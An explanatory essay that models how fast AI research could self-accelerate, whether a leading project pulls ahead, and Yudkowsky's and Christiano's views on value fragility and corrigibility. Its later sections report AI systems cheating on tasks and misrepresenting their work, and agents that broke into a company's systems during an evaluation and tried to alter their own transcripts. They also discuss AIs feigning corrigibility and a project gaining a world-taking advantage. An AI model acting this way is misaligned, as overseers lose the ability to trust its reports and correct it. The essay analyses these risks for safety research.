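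Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which row is right using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. σ is above 1 if companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by shifting the ratio of computing power to staff by more than 1%. With this method, they estimated σ at 2.58.

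They then repeated the estimate with a different unit, the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models that a research team can run. This version assumes that research needs experiments of that size, and it calculates the number by dividing the team's research computing power by the computing power of a full training run. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

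Both results come from the same spending records, in which wages were a falling share of costs. Computing power got cheaper per unit, so companies seem to have switched eagerly to it. But training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. When computing is measured in experiments instead, companies were spending more and more on something they could not replace.

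The data are not enough to show which description is correct. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put the ratio of OpenAI's research computing power to its training computing power at 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that their estimate of −0.10 could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of 9 to 1. The two sources may define an experiment differently. The size of the true ratio would not affect σ if the ratio had stayed the same every year, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

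Much depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and AIs might learn to do it better. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. This fits one set of results that Tadepalli uses, in which training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help only in large models contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. If computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, hardly any of the gain would have appeared. This does not show that progress would stop if computing power stayed at today's level, because the chips for very large models already exist.

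Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to measure directly how much the size of the budget affects what they discover. They add that testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it.

### Separate returns for efficiency and capability

The usual growth equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead models AI research as a set of tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AIs can do at all. Efficiency is how much work they do per unit of computing power on the tasks they can do, so an AI that writes better code with the same computing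 power counts as more efficient.

An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If efficiency improves without capability, AIs need almost no compute for their tasks, but the project still waits for humans to do the rest. If capability improves without efficiency, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. The lower of the two returns therefore determines whether progress eventually speeds up. Tadepalli's return on efficiency, 1.07 in the table above, is just over the threshold.

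To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli needed to know how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. No complete list of research tasks exists, so he used the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on METR's set of software and research tasks. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

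This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that AIs can do every task shorter than their time horizon and none that are longer, and that METR's tasks are representative of AI research.

Tadepalli then drew all his inputs 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

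If efficiency is the limit and its return is close to 1, the time available is closer to four years than to the year and a half suggested by the figures for language-model papers. But the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could lengthen the time further or prevent an explosion. The model also never reaches full automation, and it excludes AIs that are better than any human at choosing what to research, except as a gain in efficiency.

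Because these inputs are so uncertain, forecasts of the size of an explosion rest partly on judgement. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60% that AIs will compress more than three years of progress into less than one year after they take over AI research, and about 20% that they will compress more than ten. They assume that software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits. On that assumption, the thousandfold gain in the tables would come well before those limits.

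### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale, and calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to be sustained. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents became available, or about 60% of what is required.

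METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), written by two members of the group, calls this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies have published nothing on how much of their research spending goes to running AIs as researchers, which is a basic input to the calculation.

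Companies publish figures about their own automation, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic reports that AIs wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AIs completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. For the second figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AIs had taken it over. The company says that it used its own models to make the ratings, and it published only the totals. OpenAI and Google say that they use AI in nearly all their technical work, but do not give comparable shares. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AIs cannot yet design and build their own successors without humans, and that they will not inevitably become able to.

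Automating a high share of the work may speed up research only modestly. In Tadepalli's model, if AIs can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ now describes how easily one task can stand in for another. With α = 26% and his central value of σ = 0.61, that limit is 2.2-fold. If no task can stand in for any other, it is 1.35-fold. With α = 80%, the limits in these two cases are 62-fold and 5-fold, so most of the increase would come late in the process of automation. Anthropic's 80% is a share of code, though, and writing code is only part of research. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced humans complete in hours or days.

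### What human evolution adds

Yudkowsky had none of these figures in 2013. His main evidence about returns was the growth of intelligence in human ancestors. In terms of the growth equation, natural selection resembles a research team that never grows and never benefits from the brains it produces. We can therefore learn something from its record about β, which describes how fast improvements get harder to find, but nothing about how much it would help to have smarter researchers.

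Suppose the step to *Homo erectus* and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* each doubled ability. With constant effort, the later step takes 2^β times as long as the earlier one, so Yudkowsky's limit of ten on that ratio means β is below 3.3. If λ is 1, r is then above 0.3. Every estimate in the first table meets this condition, including those that imply a fizzle. Evolution is therefore evidence against a severe collapse in returns, but it is consistent with an r of either 0.83 or 1.26, and which value is right determines whether people have eleven years or less than three. Treating each step as a doubling is also arbitrary, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

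Evolution has an advantage over the modern data because it concerns intelligence itself. Most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can reach a given performance, and count the efficiency gains as additional researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. If smarter AIs are worth much more than additional ones, the true returns could be considerably higher than these estimates. However, human research gives a less encouraging picture of β than evolution may seem to. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that, in fields from farming to semiconductors, keeping up a steady rate of improvement has required ever more effort.

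### Whether safety research speeds up too

A short time window is less of a problem if AIs accelerate safety research as much as everything else. The growth equation shows what would have to be true for this to happen. Let S be the level of safety methods, and let β_S describe how quickly new ideas in safety get harder to find. Suppose that a fixed share of the AIs works on safety and that λ is the same in both fields. If S and A both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, the equations for the two fields combine to give

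S^β_S = 1 + (β_S/β) · (A^β − 1)

This formula does not include time, because a faster explosion leaves fewer months for safety research but the AIs also do more of it each month. If β_S equals β, S rises exactly as much as A. If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly in safety (β_S = 1.4 and β = 0.7), a thousandfold gain in efficiency brings only a 52-fold gain in safety methods.

Neither Ho and Whitfill nor Tadepalli estimates β_S. Estimating it would be hard because safety research has no equivalent of a chess rating. The formula leaves out how much safety a more capable AI requires and everything that AIs cannot speed up, such as training runs and human review.

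Experiments show that AIs can already do some of this work. Chan and colleagues cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) as a case in which AIs autonomously found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts did. Weak-to-strong research studies how a less capable supervisor can train a more capable model, as a small-scale version of humans supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The problem suits automation because researchers can test a method on tasks whose correct answers they know but withhold from the supervisor. An AI can then try many methods and keep the one that scores best.

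Success of this kind does not show how quickly AIs could work through the rest of the field. When an AI is more capable than its overseers, nobody has a list of correct answers to check its work against, and a method that does well on a small-scale version may fail on the real problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give a larger boost to research whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than to research whose results are hard to check. They describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AIs become superhuman at improving algorithms while progress on other abilities lags behind. Alignment includes both kinds of problem, and whether an AI's goals will stay good in its successors is among the hardest things to check.

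Unreliable AIs make this difference larger. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In capabilities research, a false result is usually discovered when the next model performs no better than the last. A false result about safety may go unnoticed for much longer, since a model with bad goals can behave well during tests. Alignment research done by AIs therefore needs more human checking per result, and faster AIs do not speed up that checking.

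That checking may also be getting harder. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI have become more difficult to oversee, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, and that reliably using AIs to oversee other AIs remains an unsolved problem. They also mention OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in 2026 and tried to alter their own transcripts, the kind of record that overseers depend on. As AIs take over more of the research, people may also lose the expertise they need to spot mistakes.

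A shortage of computing power could favour safety research, because studying how a finished model behaves usually takes far less computing power than training a new one. If σ is low, extra AI labour that adds little to capabilities could still do a great deal of this research. The advantage disappears for methods that researchers have to test by training large models, because those experiments need the same chips as capabilities work.

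Companies could measure some of this with data they already collect. If Anthropic marked which of its 378 categories belong to safety research, it could report how much of that work AIs complete and how fast the share is growing, separately from the 26% for all its research and development. Ho and Whitfill's experiment with randomly assigned computing budgets would also work for safety teams, at least on problems where someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

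## Why a leading project pulls ahead or is caught up

The returns on reinvestment determine how fast AIs improve, but not who gets the improvements. Yudkowsky approaches this question through economics. Even if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%. China grew faster because it could cheaply import what others had already worked out.

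His contrasting example is the hominids, the lineage that led to humans, who pulled away from chimpanzees because almost no genes passed between the two. Better brains may also have strengthened selection for even better ones. But this feedback would not have separated hominids from other primates if the new genes had spread to all of them. A local takeoff therefore needs both gains that build on each other and a barrier that keeps them in one place.

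### The conditions, pair by pair

Yudkowsky's local and global extremes differ in several such barriers, and he warns that the conditions on each list need not occur together.

Improvements pass easily between AIs of similar design, but in his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky thought that designs were too different for this. In his example, two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so they are in effect thinking in different languages, even if they run the same source code. If their code also differs, translation is harder still, and so is passing on a change to the code. It would be easier for an AI to download the same data and learn everything again. Yudkowsky conceded that AIs able to do AI theory could trade general insights, but this would require a whole community of AIs to reach that level before any one of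 them took off alone.

Hanson answered that almost every new technology starts out in many styles and then converges on one. Early cars, for example, included steam-powered models. He also distinguished an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules that developers can add or copy. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and many developers share it, no project can easily race ahead. To get ahead through architecture, a project would need a long series of deep insights. Twenty insights that each double an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that would be "nowhere near enough".

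Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Most leading language models use the Transformer, so developers can often try out one another's ideas, as Hanson expected. However, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he admired Cyc, a hand-entered database of common-sense facts. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of text, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of each AI relearning everything from the same data. But this text is also a large part of the "human content heritage" that Hanson said an AI would have to inherit, and much of it is available to every large project.

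Projects may also keep an improvement to themselves. In the local extreme they guard their research as hedge funds guard their trading methods, while in the global extreme they earn more by selling it. Yudkowsky compares an AI that sells its discoveries to the novelist Stephen King, who sells a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other books with the proceeds. The incentive to sell disappears if a discovery is powerful enough and quick enough to use. An AI that could take over the universe with it would have no reason to sell it for a billion dollars to a buyer with different goals.

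Hanson noted that as more projects compete, the best one's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows. For example, if project quality follows a bell curve, the best of three projects is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the second best, while the best of ten is only 0.54 ahead.

Leads also depend on whether capabilities arrive in jumps. Yudkowsky's example is predicting protein structure, which he expected to make molecular machinery possible. In the global extreme, nobody can solve 90% of this problem before somebody else can solve 88%. In the local extreme, a late jump turns a seven-day lead into a very large one. Hanson accepted that sudden jumps happen and counted three in the growth rate over human history. But he expected the next one to be worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information are more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees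 than like those that early farmers and industrialists faced.

Finally, a project that keeps all its gains still has to stay unified as it grows. In the global extreme, a large AI cannot move information internally fast enough, so it splits into parts with their own goals. Yudkowsky doubts that this has to happen. Evolution favoured selfish preferences and group conflicts in humans, but the neurons of a single brain, which share one genome, don't seem to compete in this way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three AIs, and concluded that "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. His count assumes that copies of the same AI share values and act on them together.

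### How a three-month lag grows or shrinks

The growth equation shows what happens to a lead when no improvements cross between projects. Suppose two projects have the same computing power and follow the same curve, with the runner-up three months behind. As in the earlier tables, λ = 1 and the leader's efficiency would initially double every six months. The runner-up always reaches the leader's present level exactly three months later, so the leader's advantage is simply the factor by which it has improved in the last three months. If the leader is at A and the runner-up at B, the equation gives

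B^(−e) = A^(−e) + e · g · τ

where e = λ − β, g is the initial growth rate and τ is the lag. When e = 0, the ratio A/B is constant at exp(g · τ).

| r | Leader's advantage at the start | Advantage when the leader has gained a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 | 1.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 1.6 | 1.4 times | 15 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 42 times |

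At r = 1, the leader stays 1.4 times ahead. At r = 1.6, its advantage grows to about 3.4 times after a year and a half and to 15 times just over three months later. At r = 0.7, the advantage shrinks to 1.1 times within five years, although the runner-up is still three months behind. The advantage grows exactly when progress accelerates. Ord likewise lists, as a danger of self-improvement, a wider gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

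Yudkowsky's seven-day lead also becomes a very large advantage in this calculation, but only if returns are high and the explosion is long. At r = 2, this lead starts as an advantage of about 3%. It grows to twofold by the time the leader has gained a thousandfold, and to about 200-fold by the time the leader has gained a millionfold.

Long generation times limit the effect. If the growth equation runs in three-month steps, a runner-up three months behind is always one step behind. At r = 2, the leader is then ahead by a factor of about 8.6 instead of 42 when it passes the thousandfold mark. A rival seven days behind would be a full generation behind for one week, then level with the leader for the next twelve weeks.

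Unequal computing power can matter more than a lag. If the leader has twice as many chips and r = 1, it doubles its efficiency every three months while the runner-up takes six, so its advantage doubles every six months. At r = 0.7, with the same difference in chips, the leader eventually becomes about five times as efficient as the runner-up, and its advantage stops growing. Hanson's list of what makes competitors unequal includes differences in resources and the tendency of earlier wins to help with later ones. A leader that attracts more investment and buys more chips could therefore pull away even without high returns.

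### Spillovers

The two projects in this calculation are as separate as hominids and chimpanzees. Real projects lose some of their lead to spillovers, because improvements reach rivals through publication, sale, copying, theft and staff who change jobs. To include them, count the gap in doublings, so that a fourfold advantage is two doublings. Then suppose that spillovers alone would close half of the gap in some fixed time. With r = 1.6 and the same initial lag of three months, this gives:

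| How fast spillovers close half the gap | Leader's advantage at a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Never | 15 times |
| Every year | 2.7 times |
| Every six months | 1.4 times |
| Every six months at first, then faster in step with research | 1.0 times |

In the third case, the leader's advantage falls to about 1.2 in the first 14 months. By then research is so fast that spillovers can no longer keep up, and the advantage grows back to its starting level. If the explosion continued beyond the thousandfold mark, the leader would pull away.

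When the gap is small, spillovers cancel the effect of returns if they close the gap at a rate of at least e times the current growth rate. At r = 1.6, halving the gap every 16 months is enough at first, but after thousandfold growth, spillovers would have to halve it every five weeks. A runner-up that keeps up early on may therefore fall behind later, unless knowledge also starts to spread faster.

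Yudkowsky claims that sufficiently large returns produce a local takeoff "regardless of other variables". In this model, that is true if the speed of spillovers is limited. In his example, a trick gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. Nobody could publish, sell or steal the trick in that time, and the finder would not want to sell it anyway.

But the claim fails if spillovers speed up along with research. If λ is at most 1, e is below 1 however large r is. A runner-up that halves its gap in the time the leader takes to double its efficiency then never falls further behind. AIs might transfer knowledge this quickly if their designs were compatible and their owners wanted to share. Large returns therefore produce a local takeoff only if improvements arrive faster than they can spread. The generation time also matters, because a rival has months to steal a new model if the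 leader needs months to train the next one. Yudkowsky himself allows one exception, which applies if very large minds inevitably break up into parts that quarrel.

### Trade and private improvements

Even rapid self-improvement may not favour a single project. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman points out that a single winner is likely only if self-improvement is the fastest route to a better AI. If an AI could improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy, its progress would depend on everyone else's. And if projects license their best algorithms to anyone who pays, others can build an equally good AI whenever it is profitable.

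Hoffman models an AI that divides its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H. Its intelligence rises with S^a · H^b, where a and b measure how much each input matters. The best share of effort for software is a/(a + b), and neither cheaper hardware nor higher earnings change it. If the two inputs matter equally, even an AI that buys all its chips from others would therefore devote half its effort to improvements that nobody else receives. If investors supply enough money for chips, the AI can devote all its effort to software.

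This resembles the position of AI companies, which buy hardware on the market with investors' money and compete through their own methods. But Hoffman assumes that a project has to develop its own software, so the model shows how private improvements can coexist with extensive trade, not whether software will stay private.

Hanson expected much of a leading project's gains to spread to its competitors, because developers share sources and standards, information leaks, and companies that depend on one another's products also gain from one another's success. He suggested that developers who feared being left behind could exchange shares, so that each would profit if another succeeded first. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added several, including how much competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, which he called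 recursivity. He thought that these two, together with the way earlier gains build on each other, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

### Hoarding during a gradual takeoff

A project might win even if progress is gradual and most of it happens elsewhere. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still puts the chance that one AI project or one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world whether or not the leader uses it, at 30% or more.

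Kokotajlo first asks how long a lead would have been decisive in the past. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. By his estimate, Germany in 1939 would have ranked about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

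The comparison has weaknesses. The German army of 1939 relied on supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided, so it might have broken down before conquering anyone. An AI company also has much less power than a country. A firm 30 years ahead in 1910 would have had superior products but no army.

Kokotajlo argues that a project could keep such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, though people often object that it would have to. In his model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own private ones, so the leader only needs the largest stock of private innovations, even if the rest of the world discovers far more. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions will remain much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build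 a bomb. A project also doesn't have to sell its discoveries straight away. DeepMind had never made a profit by 2019 and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Projects that share nothing are like two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart, although the distance between them grows as they accelerate. Public innovations act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks greatly. For example, 100 private ideas amount to a one-year lead if everyone else finds 100 new ideas a year, but to a five-week lead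 if they find 1,000.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. This effect is stronger the more widely progress is spread. But when a reader asked whether the power to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, the shrinking time lead matters less, because the leader still has at least as many private ideas as before.

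Critics also doubted that a project could afford to keep its discoveries to itself. A rival that sells its discoveries can spend the income on chips and further research. In an economy that grows very fast, investors who could pay for the largest project one year might be too poor to do so three years later. The leader could avoid some of this pressure by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as search companies keep their algorithms secret. A government could fund a secret project more easily by taxing the growing economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not extend this to smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo still thinks a company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasted several years.

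The runners-up could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be difficult because he thinks AI research depends heavily on a few talented people who talk to each other directly, whereas an embargo on goods works through the actions of millions. A successful coalition would also amount to another project that could gain the decisive advantage.

Theft may be harder to stop than Kokotajlo's 2019 argument assumed. In the interview with Rodriguez, he reported that security experts at major AI companies believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. This is second-hand, and someone with access to a company's network does not necessarily have its best model. But if the experts are right, a leader that stops publishing may keep its methods from other companies and still lose them to at least one government. A stolen model can erase a lead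 within days, though a thief without the methods that produced it could fall behind again when the leader trains its next model.

### The gaps between projects today

So far, no project has stayed in front for long. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, counted 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. It also found that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best models by about four months.

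These figures fit Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's, but they come from a period when humans still did most AI research. The feedback that would widen a lead was weak then, so both of them could have expected a small lead. Under the assumptions above, if open models were still four months behind when AIs took over the research, the leader would start with an advantage of about 1.5 times over them. At r = 1.6 and without further spillovers, that advantage would grow to about 24 times by the time the leader had improved a thousandfold.

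Frequent changes in the lead are also weaker evidence about research than they seem. If three equally capable companies each release a new best model every 21 weeks, on evenly staggered schedules, the lead changes every seven weeks even though none of them is ahead in research.

Released models can also hide a company's lead. If companies A and B release equally good models on the same day, public tests show a tie. But if A has already used its model internally for five months and B for only one, A is four months ahead. Such gaps arise because companies take different amounts of time to test a model and make it cheap enough to sell. As AIs become more useful for AI research, companies also have more reason to keep the best ones for themselves. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff while they continue to benefit from everyone else's published work.

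Holding back a model would also slow the spillovers that keep the gap small today, because rivals can study a model's behaviour and train their own models on its answers only if they can use it. The four-month lag of open models reflects a period when the leaders were selling access to much of what they built.

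## Local takeoff: the standard the lead project must meet

If one project gains a permanent lead, its AI will decide what happens to everyone else, so humans' fate will depend on how well that project has solved the problem of Friendly AI. In his first claim, Yudkowsky asks the project to solve it "well enough", and he adds in a footnote that there should preferably be some margin for error. He compares the threshold to dialling a phone number, since someone who gets nine-tenths of Yudkowsky's number right does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him.

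Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measured how closely an AI's goals match human values, and success required a score of at least 95. A leader at 61 and a runner-up at 60 would both fail, so it would not matter which of them won. A margin above 95 matters because any measurement would contain errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an AI that measures 95 has about an even chance of meeting the standard. The chance rises to about 84% for an AI that measures 97 and 98% for one that measures 99.

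No such scale exists. The sharp threshold comes from an older claim of Yudkowsky's, that human values are fragile.

### Why a near miss could lose everything

In a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He expects a future shaped by any other goals to be dull. He does not object to a strange future, and if things go right he expects a civilisation of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand.

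Yudkowsky's examples each remove one thing from an otherwise human set of values. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cares about feelings, but not about what they refer to, might always feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that cares about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although he is not sure this case is possible. He thinks more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every one would be.

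Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have no standard by which to recognise such a mistake, although people often assume it would notice. A paperclip maximiser, for example, judges every action, including a change to its own goals, by the number of paperclips that result. He also does not expect intelligence to bring boredom. Most goals call for some exploration and then for repeating the best option found so far, and the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution.

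Fragility is worse if values are also complex. Suppose human values have n indispensable parts, and a project gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is p^n. With 20 parts and p = 95%, the chance is 36%. With 100 parts, the project would need p = 99.9% to have a 90% chance. Nobody has counted the indispensable parts, and the assumption of independence may be wrong.

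Even if values are fragile, the sharp threshold needs further premises:

1. The lead project's AI becomes so powerful that nobody can overrule it.
2. It pursues its goals with great force, searching through far more options than any human could.
3. Under that much pressure, goals that lack one indispensable part of human values lead to a future with almost no value for humans.
4. Nobody corrects its goals after it has become that powerful.

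It follows that the AI's goals must be right, within a narrow tolerance, before it takes the lead for good. The premise about power is more or less part of the definition of an extremely local takeoff. The third premise is fragility, but the conclusion depends just as much on the assumptions that the AI pursues its goals forcefully and that those goals go uncorrected. People who reject the conclusion usually reject one of those two assumptions.

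A simple model shows why it matters how many options an AI searches. The AI chooses the option with the highest score, which is the option's true value plus an error that comes from the AI's slightly wrong goals. If values and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, the AI's gain over the average option is, on average, 71% of what an AI with perfect goals would achieve. This holds for a thousand options and for a million, so an AI with slightly wrong goals still achieves most of the possible gain. But if extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, then given enough options, nearly all of the highest score comes from error, and the chosen option's true value is no better than average. An AI whose goals lacked a preference for novelty would make errors of this kind, since it would give an enormous score to endless repetition of one pleasant experience.

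The phone number is therefore a good comparison only for some kinds of mistake. An AI with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty would handle most everyday requests much as an AI with the right ideas would. The two would act differently when they could choose among options that no human had considered, and a local takeoff gives the leading AI many such options.

Hanson raises a different difficulty in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his September 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He suspects that they see changes in values among our non-AI descendants as minor. But human values have changed a good deal over the centuries and will presumably keep changing. If any difference in values is fatal, then the future of humanity without AI is nearly worthless too. If moderate change is tolerable, then the threshold is less sharp than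 the phone number analogy suggests.

Yudkowsky partly answers this in the 2009 post. He accepts changes that people's own standards for improving their values would approve of, and he thinks those standards exist only in human brains. Later generations will still have human brains, but an AI would have these standards only if its makers had succeeded in giving them to it. That explains why he worries more about AI than about grandchildren, but it doesn't guarantee that human values will change for the better. Hanson's point is a reason to doubt that every difference in values is fatal, but it does little to show that the goals an AI happens to end up with would be close enough.

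### An AI that accepts correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, doesn't mislead them, and lets them change it or switch it off. Christiano argued in 2017 that a project that makes its AI corrigible can start with an imperfect AI and improve it. He described corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", where an AI that starts anywhere inside tends to move towards the middle.

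He considers an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses the off switch, the AI turns off because the overseer wants it to at that moment. It can do this without a complete theory of human values. Predicting that people object to being lied to is easy compared with inventing a successful lie, and AIs should get better at such predictions as they become more capable. An AI that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences can also work out that the overseer would want it to be more accurate, so it helps to correct the errors. When it builds a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences. An AI that pursues its own fixed version of human values would pass the errors in that version on to its successor.

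Christiano compares the fixed-goal approach to walking along a balance beam and the corrigible approach to walking along the bottom of a ravine. To put the difference into numbers, let d be the error in an AI's goals. Each new generation keeps a fraction c of the old error and adds one unit of new error, so d becomes c·d + 1. Suppose the first AI has no error and an AI stops accepting correction once d exceeds 5.

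| Fraction of the old error that remains (c) | Error after ten generations if nothing else changes | Generation in which the AI leaves the basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never |
| 1 | 10 | sixth |
| 1.2 | 26 | fourth |

Christiano expects c to be below 1 for a corrigible AI. If he is right, the lead project does not need perfect goals at the start, and small mistakes do not build up. But even at c = 0.5, a single generation that adds more than four units of new error takes the AI out of the basin. High returns on reinvestment make such an error more likely, because each generation may be a much larger step than the last. They also leave people less time to notice and correct errors.

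Yudkowsky doubts that projects should rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for people to write down formally and check. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then reconsider the same principle once it is more intelligent and draw extreme conclusions from it. Christiano replied that the AI would learn corrigibility as part of how it reasons, from humans supervising its reasoning steps, rather than being given a principle to reconsider. He conceded that anything an AI learns this way can fail in unfamiliar situations, so learned corrigibility is not adequate protection by itself.

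Corrigibility is also hard to measure. Training can reward an AI for behaving as a corrigible AI would, but overseers cannot directly see why it behaved that way. An AI that accepts correction only because it would lose a fight gets the same reward. And if the AI has another goal, such as curing a disease, it has a reason to resist anyone who would stop it. A later proposal is therefore to train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Its supporters share the hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it fully corrigible, but they do not expect an AI to become corrigible just from being trained to satisfy people's immediate wishes.

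If the basin exists, "well enough" would mean getting one disposition right, instead of the whole of human value, and keeping overseers who can use the opportunity. The AI would still have to start inside the basin, and nobody knows how wide the basin is.

### What language models have learned about human values

Language models learn from trillions of words of human writing, whereas when Yudkowsky wrote about fragility, it was natural to imagine programmers trying to write human values into a machine piece by piece. According to *Constitutional AI Alignment*, these models already understand human morality in all its complexity, in many cultural versions, so developers only need a short verbal pointer to the right part of what the model knows. The post mentions early research by Anthropic that used an instruction as brief as "Be as harmless and ethical as possible".

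This is a serious objection to the p^n calculation. Current models very likely have a concept of boredom. If a model learns human values as a connected whole, a pointer that picks out one part will probably pick out the others too, and a project would no longer have to succeed a hundred separate times.

Matthew Barnett drew a related conclusion from GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). People can now ask a model which outcomes are good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's, and he thinks this was easier to achieve than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues had expected. His claim is about specifying human values, and he does not say these researchers thought AIs would fail to understand them.

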